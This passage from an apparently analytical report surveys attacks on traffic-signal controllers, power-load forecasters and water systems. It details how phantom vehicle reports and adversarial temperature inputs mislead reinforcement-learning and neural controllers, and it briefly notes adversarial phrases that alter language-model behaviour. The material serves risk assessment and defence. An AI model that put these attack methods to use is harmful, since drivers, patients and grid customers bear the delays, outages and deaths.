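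These increases are far below 68 percent, but the attacker's ignorance may not be the reason, because the two studies used different junctions, traffic levels and simulators. The attacker in the second study also tried to change the plan, which isn't quite the same as trying to cause delay.

Huang and colleagues conclude that their attack can completely reverse I-SIG's benefit, but this depends on how large that benefit is. Using their estimate of 16.33 percent, one phantom car makes traffic about as bad as it would be without I-SIG, and several make it 3 percent worse than that. Using the earlier estimate of 26.6 percent, traffic under attack would still be about 10 percent better than without I-SIG.

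### A controller trained on honest reports

Engineers wrote I-SIG's planning rule, so researchers could find the step that gave one late car so much influence, but a reinforcement learning (RL) signal controller has no written rule to inspect. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) trained an RL controller in a simulation of a real junction in Cologne and then sent it false vehicle reports.

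The junction has four approaches with two controlled lanes each. Every ten seconds the controller receives the queue length in each lane and how long the first vehicle there has waited. All 16 numbers come from V2I reports. The controller then picks one of eight phases, none of which lets crossing traffic move at the same time. If the phase changes, the first three of the ten seconds are yellow.

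During training, the reward for each choice was

r = (W_before − W_now) / 200 + (Q_before − Q_now) / 40

W is the total waiting time of the first vehicles in the lanes, in seconds, and Q is the total number of vehicles in the queues. The divisors put W and Q on a similar scale. If a green light cuts the waiting time from 300 to 200 seconds and the queues from 30 to 20 vehicles, the reward is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

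The controller trained on accurate reports, so a long reported queue always meant real cars that a green light would clear. Under the policy it learned, the average waiting time was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under a fixed-time plan with the same traffic. This average covers all vehicles on the network at a given moment and counts each one's wait so far.

### What the attacker can see and change

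The attacker controls the reports from one approach. It knows the queue and waiting time in each of that approach's two lanes, which make up 4 of the 16 numbers, and can see which phase the lights are showing. It knows nothing about the other three approaches or the controller's internals.

The attacker can add phantom vehicles to its own two queues, up to a limit of 4, 10 or 20 per lane. It can't remove real vehicles, because those vehicles would still send their own reports, and it can't alter the other approaches. With a limit of 10 per lane, it can add up to 20 phantoms in total, compared with a single false car in the I-SIG study.

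The attacker first watches the junction in ordinary traffic and trains a small neural network to predict the next signal phase from these observations. This surrogate was right 79 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for one trained on all 16 numbers.

To choose a false report, the attacker makes this score as large as possible:

−log p

Here p is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the controller will pick the phase it would have picked with honest data. The score is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and 2.3 at p = 0.1, so a higher score means that the controller is more likely to pick a different phase. The attacker adjusts the two queue lengths in ten small steps, using the same gradient method as the attacks on forecasters. A selfish attacker would instead maximise the probability of phases that give its own approach a green light.

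### Knowing more hardly helps

The table gives the average waiting time in seconds. The attacker who always reports the longest queue uses no surrogate and adds as many phantom vehicles as the limit allows at every step.

| Attack | 10 phantoms per lane | 20 phantoms per lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Random number of phantoms | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| Surrogate, sees its own approach | 15.4 | 27.2 |
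| Surrogate, sees all approaches | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Always reports the longest queue | 17.5 | 28.4 |

Seeing the whole junction changed the wait by no more than about 1.5 seconds, and at the higher limit the attacker with the full view did slightly less damage. The attacker with no model did at least as much damage as either of these two. In a separate comparison at ten phantom vehicles per lane, a white-box attacker who could use the controller's own gradients raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 seconds for an attacker using the surrogate.

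Knowing the controller's design helps the attacker little, because the attacker can only make its own queue look longer, and making it look as long as possible is close to the best choice. The calculations in the surrogate attack mostly lead to the same strategy, pushing both queue lengths to the limit. Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in the reporting channel, and that hiding the controller's design would do almost nothing to protect it.

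A random attack nearly doubled the wait at the lower limit and tripled it at the higher one, so their claim that random phantoms fail is too dismissive. An attack that fired only at moments the surrogate rated as critical left the wait unchanged. It acted in about 4 percent of steps, although a different threshold might have made it act more often.

With the surrogate, the attacker needed to send false reports in only 77 percent of steps, and might therefore be a little harder to notice.

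The headline figures come from an unusually vulnerable controller. When the researchers trained five more in the same way, ten phantoms per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the worst of the five reached 13.3. The attack worked on all of them, but for a typical controller of this design the wait roughly doubles at that limit instead of tripling. (The paper's list of limitations still says that all the results come from a single trained controller, which this test contradicts.)

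The attack also worked at other traffic levels. Adding 20 phantoms per lane raised the wait from 2.9 to 20.9 seconds with 20 percent less traffic, and from 8.3 to 26.3 seconds with 20 percent more. The wait increased most, proportionally, on quiet roads, where phantoms outnumber real cars by a wider margin.

### Who waits longer

The extra delay fell almost entirely on drivers who had nothing to do with the false reports. With ten phantoms per lane, the average wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. On the other three approaches it rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. (These averages cover only vehicles in the controlled lanes, so they don't combine to give the 15.4 seconds for the whole network.)

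The controller gave long green lights to the phantom queue. The attacked approach had a green light 46 percent of the time without the attack, 66 percent with ten phantom vehicles per lane and 72 percent with twenty. The lights also changed less often, so yellow took up 16 percent of the time with ten phantoms per lane, down from 25 percent without the attack. Less frequent switching normally makes a junction more efficient, but here the extra green time went to a road with few real cars.

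An attacker may therefore gain from the attack as well as cause harm. In the crude attack, where the attacker always reported the longest queue, vehicles on the other approaches waited 18.3 seconds and those on the attacker's own approach waited 2.1 seconds. This attack was already both selfish and disruptive, though Saleh and colleagues say that the surrogate lets an attacker choose between the two.

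Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, found that a group of colluding vehicles could significantly cut their total travel time by sending false information to signals controlled by reinforcement learning. The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined, probably because they were competing with one another for the same green time. The smaller benefit doesn't protect drivers who report honestly.

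### One fake car that reports others

The attacker Saleh and colleagues describe needs either several Sybil identities or control of a device that reports the queue for a whole approach. They don't claim that one properly certified car can pose as ten. How hard it is to get either one depends on how the city collects its reports.

Some proposed systems would make it easier to report false vehicles. In cooperative perception, a connected vehicle reports the other vehicles that its cameras and radar detect, which helps a junction count cars that have no radio. An attacker can therefore use one false identity to report many false vehicles.

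*Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2025) tested false vehicle reports on a learned traffic signal controller. A single fake vehicle, along with the vehicles it reported detecting, raised average delay by 62.5 percent.

The controller in that study received the number of vehicles on each segment of road, how their speeds differed, and which phase was running and for how long. It could only keep the current phase or move to the next in a fixed order. The attacker was also an RL program. It chose which approaches to fill with fake vehicles and how many to add on each segment. Its reward rose with the delay it caused and fell with the number of fake vehicles it used. According to the researchers' poster, it received the same information about the junction as the controller, so it had more information than the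 attacker in Cologne. We can't tell from the two results which attack is stronger, because the controllers and traffic were different.

### Why the attacked controller still beat the fixed plan

Even with 20 phantom vehicles per lane, the average wait in Cologne was 27.2 seconds, 30 percent less than the 38.9 seconds under the fixed-time plan. Switching to the fixed-time plan in response to the attack would therefore have increased the average wait. For I-SIG, however, the published figures suggest that switching the system off would have reduced delays.

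Most of the contrast comes from how much each system improved traffic when it was not under attack. I-SIG reduced delay by 26.6 percent, so an attack had to raise delay by only 36 percent to cancel the benefit. The RL controller's waits were less than a seventh of the fixed plan's, so an attack would have had to raise them by more than 600 percent. The attack in Cologne still caused a far larger percentage increase than the one on I-SIG.

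The comparison therefore depends on how good the fixed plan was, and Saleh and colleagues don't explain how they timed it. Margins elsewhere are smaller. *Sim2Signal* (2026) compares controllers under simulated sensor noise, which is random error rather than an attack. At one junction, the average travel time was 198 seconds under the fixed plan. Under an RL controller it was 157 seconds with light noise and 191 with heavy noise, so heavy noise removed most of the controller's advantage. MaxPressure, a simple rule that compares queues before and after the junction, stayed between 158 and 164 seconds throughout.

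Accurate reports from the other three approaches probably also limited the damage in Cologne. The data showed the real queues there growing, and the controller could give them a green light at its next decision, at most ten seconds away. I-SIG, by contrast, had to fit the phantom car into its plan, however much that delayed other vehicles.

One of the Cologne tests supports this explanation. In it, a white-box attacker could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers, including those from other approaches. The average wait rose to 56.4 seconds, 45 percent longer than under the fixed plan, although the limit on each change was the same as for ten phantoms per lane. A roadside attacker couldn't do this, but someone who had broken into the computer that collects the reports might be able to.

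### How far one simulated junction can be trusted

The Cologne study is good evidence that a reinforcement learning controller can act on false queues even when its software has no flaws, and that secrecy is a poor defence. It is much weaker evidence of how many seconds of delay an attack would cause in a real city.

The controller had no data other than the vehicle reports. At many real junctions, it could check the reported queue against a loop detector or camera, and a queue that suddenly grew by 20 cars might look suspicious. The description of the controller also doesn't mention a maximum green time. I-SIG's hardware enforced one, and a similar limit in Cologne would have ended the green for the phantom queue sooner.

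Other features of the simulation may make the harm look too small. The junction was isolated, so its queues couldn't block another one. The attacker also left the reported waiting times unchanged. Claiming that the first phantom had been waiting for three minutes would probably have led to more green time.

### Attacks on networks of signals

In a road network, a queue at one junction can block the junction behind it, but the queue also reduces the number of cars that reach the junction ahead, which may reduce the overall harm.

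Chen and colleagues suggested that a group of attackers could target every junction along a main road, and that some ten-minute trips might then take more than two hours. This estimate applies the fourteenfold delay of the worst-delayed 22 percent of vehicles to a whole trip. It is best treated as an extreme case, because the same driver would have to be among the worst delayed at every junction, and each later junction would have to jam as badly as the first despite receiving less traffic.

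In a study of repairing corrupted sensor readings, Li and colleagues simulated networks of 12 traffic signals in Jinan and 16 in Hangzhou. They tested two learned controllers on unrepaired readings, with four kinds of corruption at two strengths. Average travel time was longer than under a fixed-time plan in 35 of the 48 cases, including all 16 cases in the Hangzhou network.

These attackers had more power than the one in Cologne because they could raise or lower every reading that a controller received. Their results are therefore closer to the test that gave 56.4 seconds than to a roadside attack with phantom cars. The two studies suggest that a learned controller may still outperform a fixed plan when an attacker controls the data from one approach, but often won't when the attacker controls all the data.

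More sophisticated attacks did little extra damage here too. Two of the four attacks were random noise. The other two queried the controller and used its outputs, one to make it choose a different phase and the other to steer it towards situations it rated as poor. In Hangzhou, at the lower attack strength, the average travel time under one learned controller was 568 seconds with uniform random noise, and 497 and 442 seconds with the two query-based attacks. Under the fixed plan, it was 407 seconds.

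An ideal attack should cause at least as much delay as random noise within the same limits, so the attacks that used queries were evidently far from the worst possible. They targeted the controller's next decision, and a bad decision now doesn't always cause the longest delay an hour later.

In one of the Jinan tests, evenly spread noise raised travel time under a learned controller to between 483 and 497 seconds, above the fixed plan's 428. With the same noise, travel time under a version of MaxPressure, a simpler controller, was 313 to 321 seconds. As in *Sim2Signal*, the explicit rule was less sensitive to bad readings than the learned one. Both comparisons used random errors, though, and an attacker who chose false queues to exploit MaxPressure might increase travel times more.

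### Language models that control signals

Some researchers have begun to use large language models to choose signal phases. According to *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026), these models can adapt to traffic without special training, but if given direct control, they may respond too slowly or make unreliable decisions that lead to congestion or crashes. The paper favours combining a language model with an established control method.

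No published study appears to have measured a false-report attack on a language-model signal controller. The closest work, *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025), tests an attack on a language model that predicts where vehicles will go next.

It also describes how an attacker can write text that changes a language model's behavior. Some short, meaningless phrases do this across many different inputs. A signal controller that read incident reports from the public could be exposed to such text. One that received only queue lengths would not, but phantom cars would probably still mislead it, because a false count of 20 looks the same as a real one.

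## How disruption reaches emergency services, electricity and water, and what it costs

The attacks described so far mostly delay each driver by a few minutes. A few minutes matter much more to a heart patient in an ambulance, and a blocked junction may stop a fire engine completely. Power companies also plan using forecasts, so false data can mislead them much as it misleads a routing service. Intruders have attacked water systems more directly, by taking over the controllers.

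### Marathons, ambulances and deaths

Nobody has measured how a traffic attack affects patients. The closest evidence comes from marathons, which close many roads at once on known dates. *Delays in emergency care and mortality during major US marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, 2017) studied people aged 65 or over who went into hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest in 11 US cities between 2002 and 2012.

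In the areas around the course, 1,145 of these patients entered hospital on the day of a marathon, and 323 of them (28.2 percent) died within 30 days. The share was 24.9 percent for patients who entered hospital on the same day of the week in the five weeks before and after. At that rate, about 285 of the marathon-day patients would have died, 38 fewer. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 8 extra deaths to about 69.

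Slower journeys are the likely reason. In a national registry of ambulance trips, the drive from the patient to the hospital took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon mornings, 32 percent more than the normal drive of about 14 minutes. Ambulances were not delayed once the roads had reopened in the evening, or in areas away from the course. The number of patients was normal, and hospitals treated them the same way as on other days. The pattern also held for patients with five or more chronic illnesses, who are unlikely to have been running.

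The 3.3-percentage-point rise in the death rate may reflect delays longer than 4.4 minutes. The registry timed only the drive to the hospital, and the ambulance may also have taken longer to reach the patient. A quarter of the patients drove themselves. Jena thinks they probably faced longer delays than the ambulances did, according to Wood in *Running a Risk*.

Research on hospital closures also links longer journeys to emergency care with more deaths, though less clearly. The review *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* describes work by Shen and Hsia on patients who had to travel further after their nearest emergency department closed. Deaths from heart attacks rose modestly when the journey grew by less than 10 minutes, but this effect faded after three years, while the rise lasted when the journey grew by more than 30 minutes. Other studies in the review found no consistent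 link between travel time and deaths.

A traffic attack could plausibly cause delays of this size. In the I-SIG simulations, about half the vehicles on a blocked approach lost about two and a half minutes at a single junction, so the delay from two such junctions would exceed the marathon delay. However, an ambulance with a siren can pass a queue if there is room beside it. A city also has months to plan ambulance routes around a marathon. An attack comes without warning, though it leaves the roads physically open. The marathon study is therefore good evidence that widespread road disruption can kill people, but we can't use it to estimate how many deaths an attack would cause.

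### How many disabled cars would split Manhattan

An ambulance can't pass a queue if stopped vehicles fill every lane. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how many stopped vehicles would block every lane. They assumed an attacker who breaks into many internet-connected cars and disables them all at once, which requires far more access than sending false traffic data.

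Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car then can't squeeze between them. If the cars stop at random places, the chance that a road has no way through is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ), where q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

Here ℓ is the number of lanes, n the number of disabled cars in each lane, L the length of the road and s the 14-metre gap. The term q is the chance that a given pair of cars blocks two neighbouring lanes.

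On a two-lane road one kilometre long, q is 0.028. Six disabled cars in each lane make 36 possible pairs:

1 − (1 − 0.028)^36 = 0.64

The road therefore has a 64 percent chance of being impassable, even though the disabled cars make up less than 5 percent of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. Adding a third lane with another six disabled cars cuts the chance to about 15 percent, because three cars then have to line up to block the road. The formula closely matched simulated traffic. It also matched recordings of real drivers, in which the researchers treated randomly chosen cars as stopped.

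Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. With fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, almost every junction still had a route to a hospital and a fire station. At about 13, the street network broke into separate pieces, and access to these services fell sharply. At 20, almost every street was impassable. Thirteen disabled cars per kilometre of lane is about a tenth of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30 percent of the cars on them in moderate traffic.

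A smaller attack could still cut off a neighbourhood. With 2,500 disabled cars across Manhattan, more than 95 percent of streets stayed usable overall, but in one simulated case over 70 percent of the roads just south of Central Park were impassable.

The four largest manufacturers each made about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. If an attacker disabled all of one manufacturer's cars at rush hour, the chance of splitting the city would be above 40 percent. Disabling two manufacturers' cars would raise it above 95 percent. The researchers suggest dividing connected cars among many separate networks. With 20 equal networks, an intruder who broke into one would have less than a 10 percent chance of splitting the city.

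These figures describe the first moments after an attack. They leave out tow trucks, people pushing cars aside and ambulances driving on the pavement. The threshold of 13 doesn't apply to attacks that use false traffic data, because a car stuck in a queue can move again when the queue does.

### San Francisco's blackout and its driverless taxis

Many vehicles stopped at once in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, without any attack. Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, and police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. The flashing-red safe state described earlier also needs electricity, so a blackout can remove it along with the normal signals.

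Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask the company's remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the step had worked in smaller outages.

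Such a backlog can grow quickly even if there are only slightly too few staff. Suppose they can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take six minutes to reach an operator. Waymo later declined to tell the city how many cars it has for each remote operator, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Fortune reported that the company operated hundreds of taxis in the city, so the SFCTA figure may be the number of stops rather than cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the vehicle.

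At least three taxis obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, about nine times the average delay in the marathon study. SFCTA doesn't report what happened to the patient. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

In this case, AI was driving the cars. A cautious rule that was harmless for one car caused trouble when hundreds followed it at once, even though the cars' sensors worked and nobody had falsified their data. An attacker who could turn off many traffic signals, or make many cars ask for help, might produce the same result. Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they hesitate less at junctions where the signals are out. The cars now also depend on that information being accurate.

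### False temperatures and the demand for electricity

A blackout can also begin with a bad forecast. Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment, but a large station can take hours to start. The grid operator therefore forecasts demand a day ahead and decides which generators to have running (unit commitment). On the day, the operator divides the actual demand among those generators (dispatch). If the generators can't meet it, the operator has to cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied (load shedding).

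Demand depends on the weather, because people use electricity for heating and cooling. The forecasting model may be well protected inside the utility, but its temperature data usually come from an outside weather service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested what happens when an attacker alters those temperatures by a few degrees. (This is a different group from the one that attacked I-SIG.)

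Their attacker didn't know the model's internals. One version of the attack used a surrogate model trained on the same past data as the real one. The other sent queries to the real model with slightly higher and slightly lower temperatures. Suppose the model predicts 8,250 MW at 49°F and 7,750 MW at 51°F. The slope is

(7,750 − 8,250) / 2 = −250 MW per degree

If the true temperature is 50°F, a false reading of 54°F would hide about 1,000 MW of demand. The real attack changes each hour's temperature separately, in many small steps.

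Three neural-network models forecast Swiss electricity demand, which mostly lies between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, with an average error of 1.5 to 1.7 percent on clean data. When the temperatures fed to them were wrong by up to 4°F, the average error rose to between 9 and 13 percent. A false change of one degree moved some forecasts by more than 500 MW.

If an attacker makes the forecast too high, the operator starts generators it doesn't need. On some days, this added four to five times the system's normal hourly cost of $72,000. If that is the total added over a day, the attack raised that day's cost by about a fifth.

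A forecast that is too low is more dangerous. Suppose true demand will be 8,000 MW, but the false temperatures lower the forecast to 7,000 MW. The simulated operator keeps a 3 percent reserve, so it schedules about 7,210 MW and ends up 790 MW short. In a test covering ten weeks, the operator had to shed load on 27 percent of days under the surrogate attack and 31 percent under the query attack. On at least 85 percent of days, the scheduled generators couldn't increase their output fast enough to follow a steep rise in demand.

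These percentages are probably much too high for a real grid. The simulation had only seven generators, and the operator could use only those scheduled the day before. A real operator would see demand running above the forecast and could start a fast gas turbine or buy power from a neighbouring grid. The surrogate attack also used the model's own training data, which the researchers acknowledge may have made it more effective.

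### The same attack on a network of power lines

The Swiss simulation treated the whole country as a single customer. A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), used two standard test grids with 14 and 118 connection points. In these grids, power lines have limited capacity and each place has its own demand forecast.

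An attacker who knew the layout of the smaller grid and could alter temperatures by 5°F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. Corrupting the forecast for one place was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who didn't know the layout and picked places at random also caused load shedding, but generally had to corrupt more forecasts. In a one-day example on the larger grid, an attack on five or ten local forecasts overloaded some lines and cut off some customers.

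Both grids had more than one and a half times the generating capacity they needed at the yearly peak, and neither shed any load with clean forecasts. The shortage occurred because the wrong power stations were switched on, so building more stations wouldn't have solved the problem.

An attacker may be able to start one step earlier, by falsifying the observations that feed the weather forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that crafted false observations can change an AI weather model's predictions of extreme weather while the input data still look statistically normal. The model is the same type as GenCast, which produces forecasts by gradually refining random noise. Nobody appears to have traced such an attack from a false observation to a power cut.

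### Restarting a grid after a blackout

A grid has the least room for error while restarting. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulates a local network with 123 connection points that has split into four islands after a blackout. Each island restarts in stages, and the operator uses forecast demand to decide how much to reconnect at each stage. The attacker again alters weather data.

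The most fragile island failed at its second stage after the attacker changed four weather values, and 81 percent of its demand stayed disconnected. Another failed after six changes, with 22 percent disconnected, and a third failed after eight, with about 1 percent disconnected. The fourth island restarted normally in every case.

The effect on the island depended heavily on which values the attacker changed. Eight well-chosen changes made it fail, while an ordinary attack with a budget of 72 values had no effect. Choosing sensors carefully added little to attacks on traffic forecasters. The difference may be that a demand forecast reacts strongly to the weather at a few particular hours, while errors in traffic data spread easily from one sensor to the next.

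A forecast error of less than 1 percent stopped the most fragile island. In a run with eight altered values, the operator expected demand of 2,822 kW, but the true figure was 2,844 kW, a difference of 22 kW. The same island had absorbed an error of 21 kW at the first stage. From the second stage on, the model limits how fast the batteries and other equipment that balance the island can change their output, and the 22 kW error exceeded that limit.

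In this study, a stage fails when no way of running the equipment satisfies every rule in the model. A crew on site might reconnect one fewer street and continue the restart. The 81 percent figure probably counts everything scheduled for the failed stage and later stages as lost, so a 22 kW shortfall appears as the loss of most of an island. The simulation is better evidence that restart plans need spare capacity than that four false temperatures would keep a city without power.

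### False prices and false discounts

A bad forecast doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Some factories save money by using more electricity at times when the next day's prices are forecast to be low. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) describes an attack on such a forecast using German market data. The attacker knew everything about the forecasting model and altered its inputs, such as expected wind and solar power.

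One attack tried to make the forecast as wrong as possible. Another tried to turn the day's prices upside down, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first produced forecast errors two to three times as large, yet it cost the factory far less. Four made-up prices show why:

| Hour | True price | All prices shifted down | Prices mirrored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
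| 3 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 70 | 40 |

The shifted forecast is wrong by 30 in every hour, but hour 1 is still the cheapest, so the factory's schedule doesn't change. The mirrored forecast moves production to hour 4, the most expensive hour. Ranking attacks by average forecast error, the usual measure, would put many such attacks in the wrong order.

Without an attack, the most flexible simulated factory cut its electricity bill by 8.3 percent compared with running at a constant rate. Attacks small enough to escape notice left about 90 percent of that saving. On a $10 million bill, the saving would fall from $830,000 to about $750,000. To wipe out the saving, the attacker had to make changes five times larger, which a person looking at the data would easily spot. The researchers judged what would escape notice by looking at plots, and the savings figures come from a single test month,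 November 2024. Even so, the result is a useful counterexample to studies in which a small false input leads to a large failure.

An attacker can also change electricity demand itself, rather than the forecast, by lying to customers. *How Weaponizing Disinformation Can Bring Down a City's Power Grid* (Raman et al., 2020) models fake discount messages that encourage people in Greater London to use electricity when demand peaks. If enough people followed the message, the simulated city lost power, but only when the grid was already close to its limit. The researchers also surveyed people on whether they would follow such a message and forward it to friends, which would enlarge the attack.

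If 200,000 households each switched on a 2 kW appliance in the same hour, demand would rise by 400 MW, nearly twice the 210 MW reserve in the Swiss-sized example above. A demand forecaster couldn't predict this rise from the weather or past demand, and the attacker wouldn't need access to any of the utility's computers. The result depends on how many people actually do what they say they would do in a survey, as with the false traffic warnings that Waniek and colleagues studied.

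### Intruders in the water controllers

All of these attacks on electricity were simulated. In July 2026, intruders disrupted real water systems in the United States. They did this by reaching programmable logic controllers over the internet, not by distorting a forecast. These small industrial computers run pumps and monitor things like water pressure and chemical dosing.

The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), published on July 30, says that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. The intruders changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment or, in some cases, control it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. On the same day, CISA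 (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

Minnesota was the first state to report attacks. They affected more than 30 of its water systems on July 26 and 27, the state's IT agency told The Hacker News (*Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline*, 2026). Minnesota officials reported dramatic drops in water levels before backup systems came on, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California city declares a ‘state of emergency’ after cyberattack on computer systems*). According to a state police memo, the attackers probably wanted to cause a loss of pressure and then contamination. No contamination had occurred by July 31, Lyngaas (2026) reports in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*.

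When Braham's treatment plant went offline, the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. Nobody lost service, because the water tower usually holds a two-day supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. In Plymouth, staff disconnected the controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand.

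Braham's tower helps to explain why so many intrusions did so little lasting harm. A town can live on stored water for a day or two while workers repair the plant. An electricity grid stores very little energy, so a shortfall can cause power cuts almost at once, and a short road between two junctions may fill with queuing cars within minutes. But storage doesn't protect everyone. Joshua Corman, a security specialist, told Lyngaas that a hospital without water can keep going for only two to four hours.

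Later counts were higher. The Los Angeles Times reported in August that federal agencies were investigating attacks in a dozen states. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA has since counted more than 100 internet-connected water systems that attackers targeted in July, including some that suffered no disruption. At the end of July, officials considered Iran one suspect but hadn't decided who was responsible.

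Neither federal notice mentions AI in the water systems or among the attackers' tools. The attackers didn't need AI, because the controllers were exposed to the internet and weakly protected. They may still have used it to find their targets, since the notices wouldn't necessarily include that detail.

Taking over a controller works faster and more reliably than misleading a forecast, but a locked-out operator soon knows something is wrong. An operator with a false forecast still has working controls and may see no reason to use them differently. Some intruders combine the two methods. Four days before the Minnesota attacks, US agencies expanded a warning about a campaign by Iranian-affiliated hackers who changed the readings on operators' screens and switched off alarms. Officials haven't publicly linked that campaign to the Minnesota attacks.

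### Emergency calls in Suisun City

On August 7, 2026, malicious software infected the computer network of Suisun City, California, which has about 30,000 people. The city shut down the whole network to contain the damage and preserve evidence, then declared a state of emergency. The incident affected 911 call routing, police and fire dispatch, and records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (2026).

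Dispatchers moved to the county's emergency centre to take calls. The city said that police and firefighters could still respond and that the public was in no immediate danger. No report describes a slower response to a patient or fire as a result. Some signs pointed to ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays, but officials hadn't confirmed this by August 11.

Neither the city nor the press reported that AI played any part. The software infected an office network, yet it affected emergency dispatch without any attack on traffic lights or radios. Nobody has studied this kind of disruption combined with an attack on traffic. That would have been harder to handle, because dispatchers were working from an unfamiliar place and ambulances would have needed new routes.

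### What an hour of congestion costs

Putting a price on lost time makes these harms easier to compare. In cost-benefit studies, the US Department of Transportation has long valued an hour of local personal travel at half the median hourly household income. The median household earned about $83,700 in 2024, or about $40 an hour over 2,080 working hours, so an hour of travel is worth about $20 per person. Assuming an average of 1.5 people per car, a vehicle-hour is worth about $30.

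| Simulated attack | Extra vehicle-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False 6-minute delay on one of two routes | 142 for every hour of the attack | $4,260 an hour |
| One phantom car at an I-SIG junction | 19 for every hour of the attack | $570 an hour |
| False accident warnings in Chicago, three quarters of drivers complying | At least 29,300 in one day | At least $879,000 |

The Chicago figure counts only trips delayed by at least an hour. It leaves out the time other drivers saved because some roads were emptier.

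Small losses that persist can add up to as much as one dramatic loss. Boston estimated that better timing at 60 junctions would save $1.2 million a year. At $30 per vehicle-hour, that is 40,000 vehicle-hours, or less than two per junction per day, though Boston may have used a different value of time and included fuel. An intruder who made the timing at those junctions slightly worse could do similar damage over a year without causing a memorable jam.

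Deaths would quickly outweigh the lost time. In recent years the department has valued preventing one death at more than $13 million, equivalent to 433,000 vehicle-hours. The two-route attack would have to run for more than 3,000 hours to waste that much time. A city that ranks its junctions by traffic volume alone may therefore protect the wrong ones, since a quiet junction outside a hospital could matter more than a busy one elsewhere.

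### Which harms have really happened

In the table below, "observed" means a real attack caused the harm. "Inferred" means an accident, an outage or a planned closure caused it, so an attack with the same effect on the roads might cause it too. "Simulated" means it has happened only in a computer model. Intruders who broke into computers or controllers caused all the observed harms, and none of these harms is known to have involved a manipulated forecast.

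| Harm | Grade | Part played by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of water pressure, flooding, boil-water notices | Observed, July 2026 | None reported |
| Disrupted 911 routing and dispatch | Observed, August 2026 | None reported |
| More deaths among heart patients when roads close | Inferred from marathons | None |
| Ambulance and firefighters stuck behind stalled taxis | Inferred from the San Francisco blackout | AI drove the taxis |
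| Manhattan's streets split into separate pieces | Simulated | None needed |
| Hours lost to false travel times or phantom cars | Simulated | Some of the attacked systems used AI |
| Power cuts after false temperatures | Simulated | AI forecaster misled |
| Failed restart after a blackout | Simulated | AI forecaster misled |
| Smaller savings for factories after false price forecasts | Simulated | AI forecaster misled |
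| Power cuts after fake discount messages | Simulated, with a survey | None needed |

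## Why an attack is hard to tell from a fault or ordinary congestion

No attack on a traffic forecaster has come to light, perhaps partly because one would be hard to recognise. A false jam looks the same on a map whether an attacker, a broken sensor or a software error caused it, and drivers change the real traffic as soon as they react to the false jam.

### A motorway closed only on the map

On March 10, 2026, Google Maps showed part of the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden, Germany, as closed for more than half a day, although it was open. Many drivers left the motorway to find another route, and the extra traffic affected the city most at rush hour. In the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*, the head of the transport department complains that Google took hours to correct an error it should have fixed in minutes. The city did not say what had caused the error.

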